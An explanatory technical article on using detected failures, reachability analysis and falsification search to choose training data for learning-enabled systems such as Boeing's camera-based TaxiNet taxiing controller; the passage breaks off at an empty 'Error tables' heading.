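# Using detected failures to guide data collection for learning-enabled systems

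## Failures, closed loops and the data a system learns from

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program with at least one component that affects its behaviour and was trained on data instead of having its rules written by hand. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and many robot arms. Engineers can improve these systems by using detected failures to guide data collection. They test the system until it fails, work out which situations led to the failures, gather new training examples from those situations and train it again.

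When a learned component behaves badly, its training data is the natural thing to examine and change, because there is often little else to edit. An ordinary software component has a written specification, but for a learned component, as the US National Academies observe in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is a set of training examples.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

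TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxies. A camera on the right wing takes a picture. A neural network turns the picture into two numbers: the cross-track error (how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). A short handwritten formula then turns the two numbers into steering. In the version that Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, a simulated Cessna rolls at a constant 5 metres per second and turns at the rate

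u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂),

where p̂ is the network's estimate of the cross-track error and θ̂ its estimate of the heading error. The minus signs steer the aircraft back against whatever offset the network reports. Only the network is learned, but it is the part nobody can repair by reading it: *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar taxiing system whose network has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

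The *state* of the aircraft is its position across and along the runway, and its heading. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, here the network and the formula together. The system runs in *closed loop*, meaning that each action changes what it observes next. A steering command moves the aircraft, the camera then sees a slightly different stretch of runway, and the next estimate is based on that view. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore uses separate symbols for the real state, s, and the estimated state, s_est. The controller acts on s_est while the aircraft moves from s, so a mistake can grow over a run, or the loop can correct it.

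A *rollout* is one run of the policy in closed loop, in simulation or in the world. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) used 30-second rollouts in a flight simulator. Testing the aircraft requires rollouts, because showing the network shuffled photographs tests only the network.

The *failure set* is the set of states that count as failure. For the runway that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed most closely, it is every state 10 metres or more from the centreline, where the aircraft has left the runway. The choice of failure set strongly affects how many failures are counted. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the system's specification, and Boeing's specification required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues started some rollouts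 as far as 8 metres out, so they relaxed this to require only that the aircraft get within 1.5 metres in ten seconds and then stay there. Across more than 4,000 random rollouts, 55.2% met the relaxed requirement. About 45% failed it, roughly five times the 9.1% that left the runway.

TaxiNet's network learns from pictures, each paired with a *label*, the correct answer for that picture. Here the label is the true position, which the simulator supplies. Many robots learn actions directly, without estimating position, through *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. The *expert* is whatever supplies the correct action for a state, which may be a person, a planning program or a controller. For the taxiing aircraft, it could be the steering formula above, using the true position instead of an estimate. The demonstrations limit what a policy trained this way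 can learn. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a car that may never learn to turn left because its expert mostly turned right.

Inputs unlike the training data are called *out-of-distribution*, though Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally accepted precise definition. Sometimes conditions have changed, as when a drone flies at night using a vision model trained on daytime pictures. But a model can also do badly when conditions have not changed, because its finite training set held too few examples of some rare input.

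An unusual image is not necessarily a dangerous one. When Chakraborty and colleagues compared clear and overcast mornings, the raw images looked quite different, but the states that led the aircraft off the runway were nearly the same, because the system averages away most of the colour difference before the image reaches the network.

### Wrong estimates and lost aircraft

A wrong position estimate is an error in one component, and it doesn't always cause a failure of the whole system, such as leaving the runway. Component errors are an appealing proxy for system failures because measuring them only requires comparing the estimated position with the true one for each image, without a rollout.

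Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the network's error at a starting state predicts failure. They marked each starting state as bad if the error there exceeded a threshold, then compared these states with the ones from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with a large error, probably because the steering formula compensated for the network's mistakes along the way, but it left the runway from some states with a small error. Raising or lowering the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

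A large error in the network's position estimate can be harmless. If the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and the network reports 6, the command still steers it left, which is the correct direction. Close to the edge, the aircraft has no room for such an error. A team that collected data wherever the network's error was largest would spend part of its effort on states where the error is harmless, and would miss some where a smaller error does harm.

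A system can fail even without a component error. When Chakraborty and Bansal replaced the network's output with perfect estimates, the aircraft still left the runway from some starting states. Fremont and colleagues made the same substitution in the failures they had found, and all of them disappeared. These results are compatible because the studies used different starting states. Fremont and colleagues used only positions from which the aircraft could always return to the centreline in time, while Chakraborty and Bansal covered the runway up to its edges and headings up to 28 degrees off the centreline.

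The substitution helps diagnose a failure before anyone collects more data. If perfect estimates remove the failure, better training data for the network might also remove it. If the failure persists, more images will not help, because the fault lies in the controller or in where the aircraft started.

### States that lead to failure and states that cannot be saved

A *failure-inducing state* is one from which the current policy will reach the failure set, though a better policy might not. An *unrecoverable state* is one from which no available action avoids the failure set. Every unrecoverable state is therefore failure-inducing under any policy, but some failure-inducing states are recoverable. Most of the value of new training data lies in these recoverable states.

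Chakraborty and Bansal found states that led to failure but were recoverable. From certain positions on the right of the runway, in the morning, the aircraft steered towards a painted side marking as if it were the centreline, and left the runway. When they covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour and ran the same start again, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally at night, when the marking was too dark to see. The same aircraft with the same steering formula could therefore recover once its estimates improved. An expert could label such a state with a correct action, and the policy could learn it.

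Now suppose the aircraft is one metre from the edge, rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 30 degrees outward. If it turns back at a steady rate ω (in radians per second), then by the time it is parallel to the runway it has drifted a further

(5/ω)(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 0.67/ω metres

sideways. To stay on, it needs that drift to be under one metre, so ω has to exceed 0.67, or about 38 degrees per second. An aircraft that can turn at 40 degrees per second has a way out. One limited to 20 degrees per second drifts 1.9 metres and leaves the runway, however good its training data.

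The example also shows that whether a state is unrecoverable depends on which actions are available. In Chakraborty and Bansal's test, the aircraft failed from some states even with perfect estimates, but this doesn't prove those states unrecoverable, because the steering formula and the speed were both fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues later allowed the aircraft to slow down as well as steer. In one case, this kept it on the runway after it had come too close to the edge, where the ordinary controller would have taken it off.

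Engineers can compute the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all states from which the system reaches the failure set within a given time. When computed for the current policy, the tube contains both unrecoverable states and states from which a different action would still prevent failure. Engineers need to separate the two when collecting data, because an expert placed in an unrecoverable state cannot demonstrate how to stay on the runway. Useful demonstrations start earlier, while the system can still recover.

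### Why more of the usual data is a slow remedy

Gathering more data of the kind a system already has is the obvious response to a failure, but it is slow when failures are rare. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) writes the failure probability as μ = P(f(X) = 1), where X is one random rollout and f(X) equals 1 if that rollout enters the failure set. On average, n random rollouts contain nμ failures. The same arithmetic applies to states. If 1 state in 1,000 matters, 10,000 random samples contain about 10 useful ones, and somebody has to store and perhaps label the other 9,990. Getting 1,000 useful examples takes about a million samples. If only 1 state in 100,000 matters, a batch of 10,000 has a roughly 90% chance of containing none.

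Chakraborty and Bansal found that random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce the side-marking failure once, at about six seconds a run. At that rate, producing a thousand occurrences of this one failure on one runway would take about ten days of computing. Ordinary taxiing would probably produce it even less often, since the aircraft presumably stays nearer the centreline than it does in random starts.

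Dangerous events are rare and scattered across a space with many variables, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024) name in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Light, weather, markings, position and speed combine in more ways than any sample covers. The paper is about cars, but an earlier version from 2022 extends the point to medical diagnosis and aerospace systems.

Training makes the shortage worse. Standard methods minimise average error, and the National Academies warn that they do so partly by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. A network that is wrong on all of those 1-in-1,000 states loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy, so correcting these errors would barely reduce the average error that training minimises.

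### The cycle

The alternative is to let the failures choose the data. The work goes round in five steps:

1. Detect failures, by running the system in closed loop against an explicit failure set.
2. Find the states behind them, and if possible the cause.
3. Collect data from those states and label it with the correct estimate or action.
4. Retrain the learned component.
5. Check the whole system again, including the places where it used to work.

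After the fifth step, the process starts again from the first. Chakraborty and colleagues insist on repeating the steps because a retrained controller may have failures that the old one did not.

Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet through this cycle once. Only 55.2% of rollouts met the requirement, so they plotted performance against time of day, cloud and distance along the runway. The aircraft did poorly in the early morning. It also did poorly on clear afternoons, when its shadow fell across the picture, and switching shadows off in the simulator removed the fluctuations in performance. It veered off around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings.

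They then built a new training set of the same size, with pictures chosen to cover a wide range of conditions. The success rate rose to 82%, but a close variant trained on more evenly spread samples still could not handle the crossing. So they took 50% of the pictures from the stretch around the crossing, up from 20%, with some extra weight on the start of the runway, and the success rate reached 86%. The number of pictures stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the choice of pictures.

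But the final network did worse than its predecessor on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the 82% network and its data and trained it further with 20% more pictures, all from the crossing. Success fell to 73%, whereas adding the same amount of general data raised it to 85%. Even when developers know where a system fails, they still have to work out how much data to collect there and how to mix it with the rest. The researchers also say that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system.

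Once a system is in service, the cycle has to draw on whatever the machines record. Sinha and colleagues use the term data lifecycle for this process, in which engineers deploy robots, evaluate and improve them, and deploy them again. A fleet produces far more data than anyone can store or label, so engineers need a rule for what to keep. The simplest is to hold recent data in a buffer and upload it when there is an incident. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is insufficient, because a system reliable enough to deploy almost never fails outright, even though its learned components often make mistakes. If a drone crashes once in 100,000 flights and misjudges something on every tenth, the incident rule keeps data from one of those flights and discards about 10,000 informative ones. They also doubt that simply adding operational data to the training set will fix very rare failures, and they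 want more diverse data, grouped by the conditions it came from. Their paper poses research questions and reports no experiments, but its argument about incidents rests mostly on arithmetic.

A National Academies report calls a continuous improvement loop "a requirement for systems operating in open worlds", where a system can encounter new things even within its intended operating limits. In the report's example, a car meets an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and engineers have to collect training data on it, retrain the perception system and adjust the path planning. They also need fresh data for verification, which the report proposes that a separate team collect.

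This loop starts from novelty, whereas the five-step cycle starts from a failure, and the two triggers catch different things. A novelty detector might flag the strange vehicle before anyone has hit one. It would have much less reason to flag a painted line at the side of a runway, and the report acknowledges that novelty detection is never perfect.

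## Computing which states lead to failure

A rollout shows whether one starting state leads to failure, so covering a whole runway takes a separate rollout for every combination of position, heading, time of day and weather. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, instead works backwards from the failure set and finds all the starting states that lead to it, called the backward reachable tube, in one computation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automated aircraft landing and aerial refuelling among the technique's earlier uses.

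### Turning failure into a distance

Whether the aircraft leaves the runway is a yes-or-no matter. The method replaces it with a number, the *signed distance* l(x) from a state x to the failure set. This is positive outside the failure set, zero on its border and negative inside. For a runway with edges 10 metres from the centreline,

l(x) = 10 − |p|,

where p is the aircraft's distance from the centreline. At 6 metres out l is 4, and at 12 metres it is −2.

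The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest value that l takes along the path the aircraft will follow from x, between the present time t and a final time T:

V(x, t) = min of l over the path from t to T.

Suppose the aircraft starts 6 metres from the centreline, swings out to 8.5 metres and then returns to the centreline. At its closest, it is 1.5 metres from the edge, so V at the start is 1.5. If it swings out to 10.5 metres instead, V is −0.5, even if it steers back onto the runway afterwards. The backward reachable tube is the set of states where V is at most 0.

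Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable *set*, which contains only the states that end in failure exactly at time T. The set would omit a state from which an aircraft runs onto the grass and comes back before T, so safety analysis uses the tube.

### Working backwards from the edge

Taken literally, the definition of V still calls for a rollout from every state. The saving comes from a relation between neighbouring states. If the policy carries the aircraft from x to x′ in a short time δ, then

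V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + δ) }.

The closest approach happens either now or later, and V(x′, t + δ) already covers everything later. Suppose the policy carries the aircraft from A, 6 metres out, to B at 8 metres and then to C at 10.5 metres. The signed distances are 4, 2 and −0.5. Working backward, V is −0.5 at C, min{2, −0.5} = −0.5 at B, and min{4, −0.5} = −0.5 at A, so all three states belong to the tube. Computing V for any other state from which the policy leads to B takes one comparison, without simulating the rest of the journey again.

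As δ shrinks to zero, the relation becomes the *variational inequality* that V satisfies:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here π(x) is the policy's action at x, f is the rate at which the state changes under that action, and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f is therefore the rate at which V changes along the aircraft's path. It cannot be negative, because the minimum covers less of the future as time passes. l − V cannot be negative either, because the smallest distance from now on is never larger than the present distance.

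The equation requires at least one of these two quantities to be zero at every state and time. Where l equals V, the aircraft is at its closest approach. Elsewhere, the closest approach is still ahead, and V stays constant as the aircraft moves towards it. A solver starts at the final time T, where V equals l because no time remains, and steps backwards.

### The current policy and the best available action

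Because the equation contains π(x), its solution describes the current policy, flaws included. To find the unrecoverable states, engineers replace the policy's action with the best one available, so that ∇V · f(x, π(x)) becomes

max over u of ∇V · f(x, u).

The tube then shrinks to the states from which no action can prevent failure. Subtracting this smaller tube from the current policy's tube leaves the states where the policy fails but another action could still prevent failure. These are the states worth having an expert demonstrate recovery from. The computation also yields the maximising action at each state, so if engineers have a good model of the system, it can supply the action an expert would otherwise demonstrate.

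Wind or another vehicle may interfere. Bansal and colleagues treat such a disturbance as an opponent that always responds to the control in the most harmful way, so the term becomes a maximum over controls of a minimum over disturbances. The guarantee covers the worst case, but the resulting tube includes some states that would be recoverable in calmer conditions.

The earlier example of an aircraft turning back from the runway's edge has a general form. As an illustration, take a vehicle with speed v and maximum turn rate w, pointing outwards at angle a. If it turns inwards as hard as it can, its heading after s seconds is a − ws and its sideways speed is v sin(a − ws). Adding up that speed until the vehicle runs parallel to the edge, at s = a/w, gives a drift of

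(v/w)(1 − cos a).

At a speed of 5 metres per second, a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second and a heading of 30 degrees, the drift is 1.34 metres. On a runway with edges at 10 metres, offsets beyond 8.66 metres are unrecoverable at this heading. The manoeuvre takes about 1.05 seconds, so the computation needs a horizon of at least that length. With a horizon of half a second, it would flag only offsets beyond 9.03 metres.

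Now suppose the current policy holds its heading for one second before it starts the same hard turn. It drifts a further 5 sin a metres, and fails from states where a prompt turn would have worked:

| Outward heading | Unrecoverable beyond | Late-turning policy fails beyond | Width of the recoverable band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.66 m | 8.37 m | 1.29 m |
| 30° | 8.66 m | 6.16 m | 2.50 m |
| 45° | 7.07 m | 3.54 m | 3.54 m |

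At 30 degrees, a demonstration should therefore start at 7 metres rather than 9, to show the policy a turn that it currently makes too late.

States where V is exactly 0 are not always unsafe. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) correct earlier theorems that equated V ≤ 0 with the unsafe states under conditions that were too weak. The failure set must include its own border, as "10 metres or more" does. If there is a disturbance, the motions it can cause must also form a convex set, meaning that any motion between two possible ones is possible too. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push fully left or fully right but not by any amount in between, and V is 0 at some states from which the controller can still avoid the obstacle. Hirsch and colleagues do not consider this an immediate concern for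 practitioners.

### A million pictures of a runway

Solving the equation requires the policy's action at every state. For an aircraft that steers by camera, nobody can write this action as a formula, because nobody has a formula for what the camera sees. Chakraborty and Bansal used a flight simulator instead. They placed the aircraft at a state, rendered the picture, passed it through the network and the steering formula, and recorded the resulting turn rate. They repeated this on a grid with 101 values each for distance from the centreline, distance along the runway and heading, just over a million states in all. The search therefore runs over the three numbers that describe each state rather than the 216,000 that make up each picture.

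The equation was solved once with the network's estimates and once with perfect ones. The tube for perfect estimates lay entirely inside the tube for the network's estimates, and the difference was largest near the runway's edges. The states that are only in the larger tube are those from which better perception could prevent failure.

Chakraborty and colleagues then added time of day (morning, evening or night) and cloud cover (clear or overcast) to the three state variables. They replaced the grid with the method from Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020), which represents V by a neural network. This network is separate from the one that reads the camera pictures. It takes a state, the environmental conditions and a time, and estimates V. Training penalises any departure from the variational inequality and any difference between V and l at the final time, so nobody has to supply correct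 values of V.

The team sampled about a million states, up to 15 metres either side of the main runway's centreline and with headings up to 30 degrees, and looked 10 seconds ahead. The computation took about 15 hours, including two to train the value network. Most of the rest was spent rendering pictures and running the camera network. They estimated that a million rollouts, at six seconds each, would take about 70 days. Rollouts take longer because each one renders a new picture at every step, while the reachability computation needs only one picture per sampled state.

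The 70 days are for an exhaustive search, and one that concentrated on suspicious regions would need fewer rollouts. The advantage over a grid was also small for a system of this size, since the grid method would have taken about 19 hours. The team expects the gap to widen for systems with more state variables. They also had to train a separate value network for each of five runways, because training one network for all five was unstable.

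In all conditions the aircraft failed when it started too close to an edge, especially if it pointed outwards. The tube was lopsided because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view of the centreline from the left side of the runway. In the evening the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera image, but the tube hardly changed. Fremont and colleagues had found that shadows did affect performance, perhaps because their stricter requirement also counts deviations in which the aircraft stays on the runway.

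Part of the night tube was smaller than the morning tube, although the researchers had expected the camera-based controller to do worse in the dark. To find out why, they ran the aircraft from a state 110 metres along the runway that was in the morning tube but not the night tube. The cause was again the painted side marking, which the camera network mistook for the centreline in the morning but not at night. From a state 190 metres along that was only in the night tube, the aircraft drifted off because the centreline itself was too dark.

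Comparing two tubes therefore cut the search for a cause to one or two rollouts. The comparison is also a more specific guide to what data to collect than the overall failure rate. The daytime failure suggests collecting pictures that have a bright side marking and are labelled with the true position, and the night failure suggests collecting pictures with a faint centreline.

### Labels from the tube and labels from the network

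Once engineers have a tube, they can label any number of pictures automatically. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, computed 12 tubes on a grid, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. For each tube, they drew 20,000 random states, rendered a picture from each state, and labelled the picture failure-inducing if the state lay inside the tube and safe if it lay outside. They then trained a detector on the resulting 240,000 pictures to predict from a single image whether the aircraft is heading for failure.

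Chakraborty and colleagues repeated this with the DeepReach tubes and tested the detector in evening light, which was absent from its training data, on the same three runways and two new ones. On average it caught 98.0% of the failure-inducing pictures and classified 94.3% of all pictures correctly. They then adjusted the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set the threshold so that it catches a chosen share of failures, here 99.5%. Detection rose to 99.2%, but accuracy fell to 89.8% because the detector raised more false alarms. The 99.5% guarantee did not strictly cover this test because the held-out examples included neither evening light nor the new runways. Most of the remaining mistakes were near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical pictures can have different labels.

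When an alarm from this detector slowed the aircraft, the tube shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the analysed volume. The team also used some of the failure pictures to retrain TaxiNet's camera network.

Computing a tube is laborious, so a signal that is easier to compute would be useful if it picked the same states. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the tube with three alternatives. The first, the network's prediction error, picked the wrong states at every threshold, as described earlier.

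Another common signal is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same task. The team trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and marked a state as a failure if their predictions varied by more than a threshold. In one corner of the state space, where the aircraft leaves the runway, all five confidently gave wrong answers, so the method missed those failures. Near the middle of the state space, the five disagreed even though the aircraft taxied safely. The marked region also changed a lot with the threshold.

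The remaining alternative, SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), measures how unfamiliar a picture is to one trained network. It computes how the prediction would change if the network's weights changed slightly, and flags a picture when the change points in directions that the training pictures rarely produced. SCOD matched the tube more closely than the other two signals but still missed much of the left half of the state space.

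All three signals apply to a single prediction and don't account for the aircraft's motion. They don't measure how far away the edge is, or whether predictions from the next few pictures will correct the error. Five networks trained on the same pictures can also share the same gaps, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

The comparison somewhat favours the tube, because the team treated the tube it had computed as the correct answer. For prediction error, the team also ran the aircraft from one state of each kind, and both rollouts agreed with the tube. All this evidence comes from one aircraft system.

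### Limits of the computation

A tube computed from simulator images describes the simulated aircraft. If the simulator draws a side marking brighter than it looks on a real runway, the tube will contain failures that never occur and may lack some that do. Chakraborty and colleagues note that real measurements could replace the simulated ones, but collecting them on safety-critical hardware is expensive and not always practical. The tube also covers only the conditions that someone chose to vary, which in their case included overcast mornings but not fog.

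The number of state variables is a harder limit for grid methods. Adding a fourth variable with 101 values, such as speed, would increase Chakraborty and Bansal's grid from about 1 million states to 104 million. The later TaxiNet analysis took roughly 13 hours per million pictures, and at that rate producing the actions alone would take nearly two months. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) puts the practical limit of grids at five dimensions.

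DeepReach avoids the grid, but its V is an approximation. According to the same 2023 paper, there was no known method for accurately verifying a tube in high dimensions. If the estimate of V is off by 0.3 metres, a state with a true margin of 0.2 metres can land on the wrong side of the boundary. Such an error undermines a safety guarantee but does less damage to a data-collection plan, where a wrongly flagged state adds one unnecessary example and engineers can check a sample of flagged states with ordinary rollouts. Missed failures are worse, because nobody collects data in those states.

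### Failures that nobody can write as a distance

The runway problem has a simple l and known equations of motion. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has neither, since nobody can easily write down a distance to "spilled" or an equation for how the bag deforms. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from recordings. Their method uses a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts how z changes after an action. People label images in which a failure is visible, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative for those and positive for the rest. The value function then follows the same backward relation as before:

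V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V(z′) },

where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. In practice the team solves a slightly modified version with reinforcement learning, which improves its estimates by trial and error inside the world model. Because of the maximum over actions, the result approximates the unrecoverable states, whichever policy happens to be running.

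The first test of the method used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem for which a grid gives an accurate answer. The image-based version classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a version that had the true position and equations. Starting from 250 states where escape was possible, the image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the other version 246 times.

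The team then trained a world model on recordings of only straight driving and left turns. The method classed states as unsafe if escaping them required a right turn. This error matters for data collection because a plan that skips states judged unrecoverable would skip those where demonstrating a right turn would help.

In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. In one 28-step recording, the failure classifier reacted only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen and the images first showed a failure. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks had begun to tip, so corrective data for this failure would have to come from before that step.

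The researchers used V to override dangerous actions, not to choose training data. In the block task, overriding reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm with a bag of Skittles, the initial policy had learned a bad grip and spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the override, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those four spills were a single sweet.

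The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but the override failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's. The researchers suspect that the model's predictions did not transfer to the M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so it needs some recordings of failures. They offer no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

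### Verification that chooses the training states

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) use safety analysis during training to choose which states to train the controller on. Working forwards from a starting state, they compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within K steps. If this region does not intersect the failure set, the starting state is verified as safe.

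The camera is again the obstacle, and they replace it with an image generator. From a state and a short list of numbers z, which stands for lighting, texture and other variation, the generator draws the picture the camera might see. The verification covers all values of z at once. For the starting states, the method relies on a random sample. If m of N sampled states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

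m/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The experiments used 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, which makes the subtracted term about 0.03. If 1,900 of the 2,000 states pass, the guaranteed probability is about 92%. "Semi-probabilistic" in the title means that the guarantee is probabilistic over starting states but covers the worst case over appearances.

During training, the method keeps one pool of random starting states and another of the states for which safety is hardest to verify. It scores difficulty mainly by how quickly the reachable region spreads towards the limits. A vehicle near the middle of its lane but drifting outwards fast gets a high score, so the method can select that state well before any failure. The method draws a fixed share of each training batch from the difficult pool, favouring the hardest states. As the controller improves on some of these states, harder ones replace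 them. The number of steps K also grows in stages, so the controller has to stay safe for longer.

Ma and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft taxiing, lane following in simulation and with a small physical car, and simulated drone flight. They report clearly higher guaranteed safety than three earlier methods, with strong ordinary performance. However, the guarantee assumes that for every real picture, some z makes the generator produce a close match. To check this, they report the average error on test images, which can hide a few bad mismatches. The images were also tiny, at 8 by 16 grey pixels for the aircraft and the cars and 64 by 64 pixels for the drone.

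A state can also be hard to verify even if the controller would not fail from it. The computed region deliberately overestimates where the system can go, so some of the selected states may already be safe. The conference paper compares two kinds of image generator but not different ways of choosing the starting states, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of data.

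## Searching for failures and turning them into a collection plan

Reachability analysis needs a short list of state variables and the policy's action at every state. Engineers have neither for a car in traffic, because the situation includes the position, model and colour of every nearby vehicle, and they can only find out what the car will do by running it. They can still search for failures by trying scenarios and using the results to choose what to try next. This produces a list of failures rather than the full set of failure-inducing states. To turn the list into a data collection plan, engineers have to work out what the failures have in common and where to find more examples like them.

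### Falsification

*Falsification* is the search for any input that makes a system fail. It usually treats the system as a *black box*, only supplying inputs and observing results. An engineer describes a scenario as a list of values x, such as the starting positions of the vehicles and the brightness of the light. A simulator runs the scenario and returns a score ρ(x), which is positive if the system met its requirement and negative if it did not. The search looks for the x that minimizes ρ(x).

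For the taxiing aircraft, ρ could be the smallest signed distance to the runway's edge during the rollout. This is the value V from the reachability computation, obtained for one starting state at a time. If two rollouts both stay on the runway, one with 6 metres to spare and the other with 0.5, a yes-or-no test gives the same result for both. The score shows that scenarios near the second are more promising places to search for failures.

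*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit built around this kind of search. In one example, a simulated self-driving car has to steer around a disabled car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the disabled car was orange. The network failed to detect the cones in front of the orange car, so the lane change started too late and the two cars collided. This failure is easy to turn into an instruction to collect pictures of traffic cones in front of orange vehicles.

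The toolkit offers two kinds of search. Passive samplers don't use earlier results. They spread scenarios over the whole space, either at random or with a *Halton sequence*, which leaves fewer gaps and clusters than random points do. Active samplers use the scores to choose new scenarios. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws a batch of scenarios, shifts its sampling towards the ones that scored worst, and draws again. Active samplers tend to find many similar failures quickly, while passive ones tend to find a more varied set. That variety is needed for training data, although a single failure is enough to show that a system is unsafe.

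Developers can also retrain a system directly on the failures that falsification finds. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, which changes the paths of other vehicles in a recorded drive to cause collisions, traffic violations or discomfort. AdvSim simulates what the car's laser scanner would measure, runs the complete driving system, and keeps the most harmful change. The changes raised the number of collisions by 376%. After the developers retrained the system on the original data plus the adversarial cases, it collided in 17.7% of cases. Dietterich leaves open how much it would help to repeat the process. He also points out that collisions are far more common in these scenarios than in normal driving, so the 17.7% does not estimate the risk on the road.

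### Guiding the search with a surrogate

When each run takes a lot of time or compute, a search should make as much use as possible of every result. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a *surrogate*, a statistical model that is fitted to the results so far and is quick to evaluate. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried scenario x from the results of nearby ones. It also gives an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger where fewer scenarios have been tried. The system under test reports only whether it failed, so they convert the prediction into a failure probability F(x).

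The method also needs an operating model p(x), which describes how likely each scenario is in service. In every round it picks three new scenarios:

- To explore, it picks a scenario where σ(x) is large.
- To locate the border of a failure region, it picks a scenario where F(x)(1 − F(x)) + 0.1σ(x) is large. The first term peaks at 0.25 where F(x) is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 where F(x) is 0.9.
- To sample the failures themselves, it draws at random from the scenarios where F(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5, favouring those with a high p(x).

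The exploring and border picks also favour likely scenarios at first, but this preference fades over the rounds, so the search eventually covers unlikely ones too. In each round, the system runs the three chosen scenarios, and the method refits the surrogate to all the results.

Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images during a landing approach. Each scenario is defined by the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A flight simulator renders the image, and the network fails if it does not detect the runway. According to Dietterich, 57.2% of the guided samples fell in failure regions, compared with 0.6% of random ones.

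The 0.6% is unsurprising, because random samples drawn from the operating model fail, on average, at a rate equal to the failure probability, which Dietterich gives as 0.0058. The 0.6% may be this estimate rounded rather than a separate count. The 57.2% partly reflects the design, because the method aims a third of its picks inside the predicted failure regions and another third at their border. Many of these failures may be near-duplicates, so a guided sample is not necessarily 95 times as useful for training as a random one.

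Nor does the 57.2% mean that the detector fails on most landings. To recover the true failure probability, Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 scenarios and weight each by its likelihood:

estimated failure probability = (sum of p(x) over predicted failures) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points).

The same weights help guide data collection. Steep approaches can fill a large part of the failure region but still deserve little of the collection budget, because pilots almost never fly them.

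Dietterich proposes putting this search inside the training process. Engineers train the component, fit a surrogate, select a batch of new cases, and produce a training example for each in simulation. They then retrain and repeat until the data cover the state space well, including the hazardous states. The runway example has only two scenario variables, and Moss and colleagues warn that their grid may not scale well to more. Its failures are also missed detections in single pictures, so a team would still need closed-loop runs to find out which of them matter, as with TaxiNet's estimation errors.

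### Error tables

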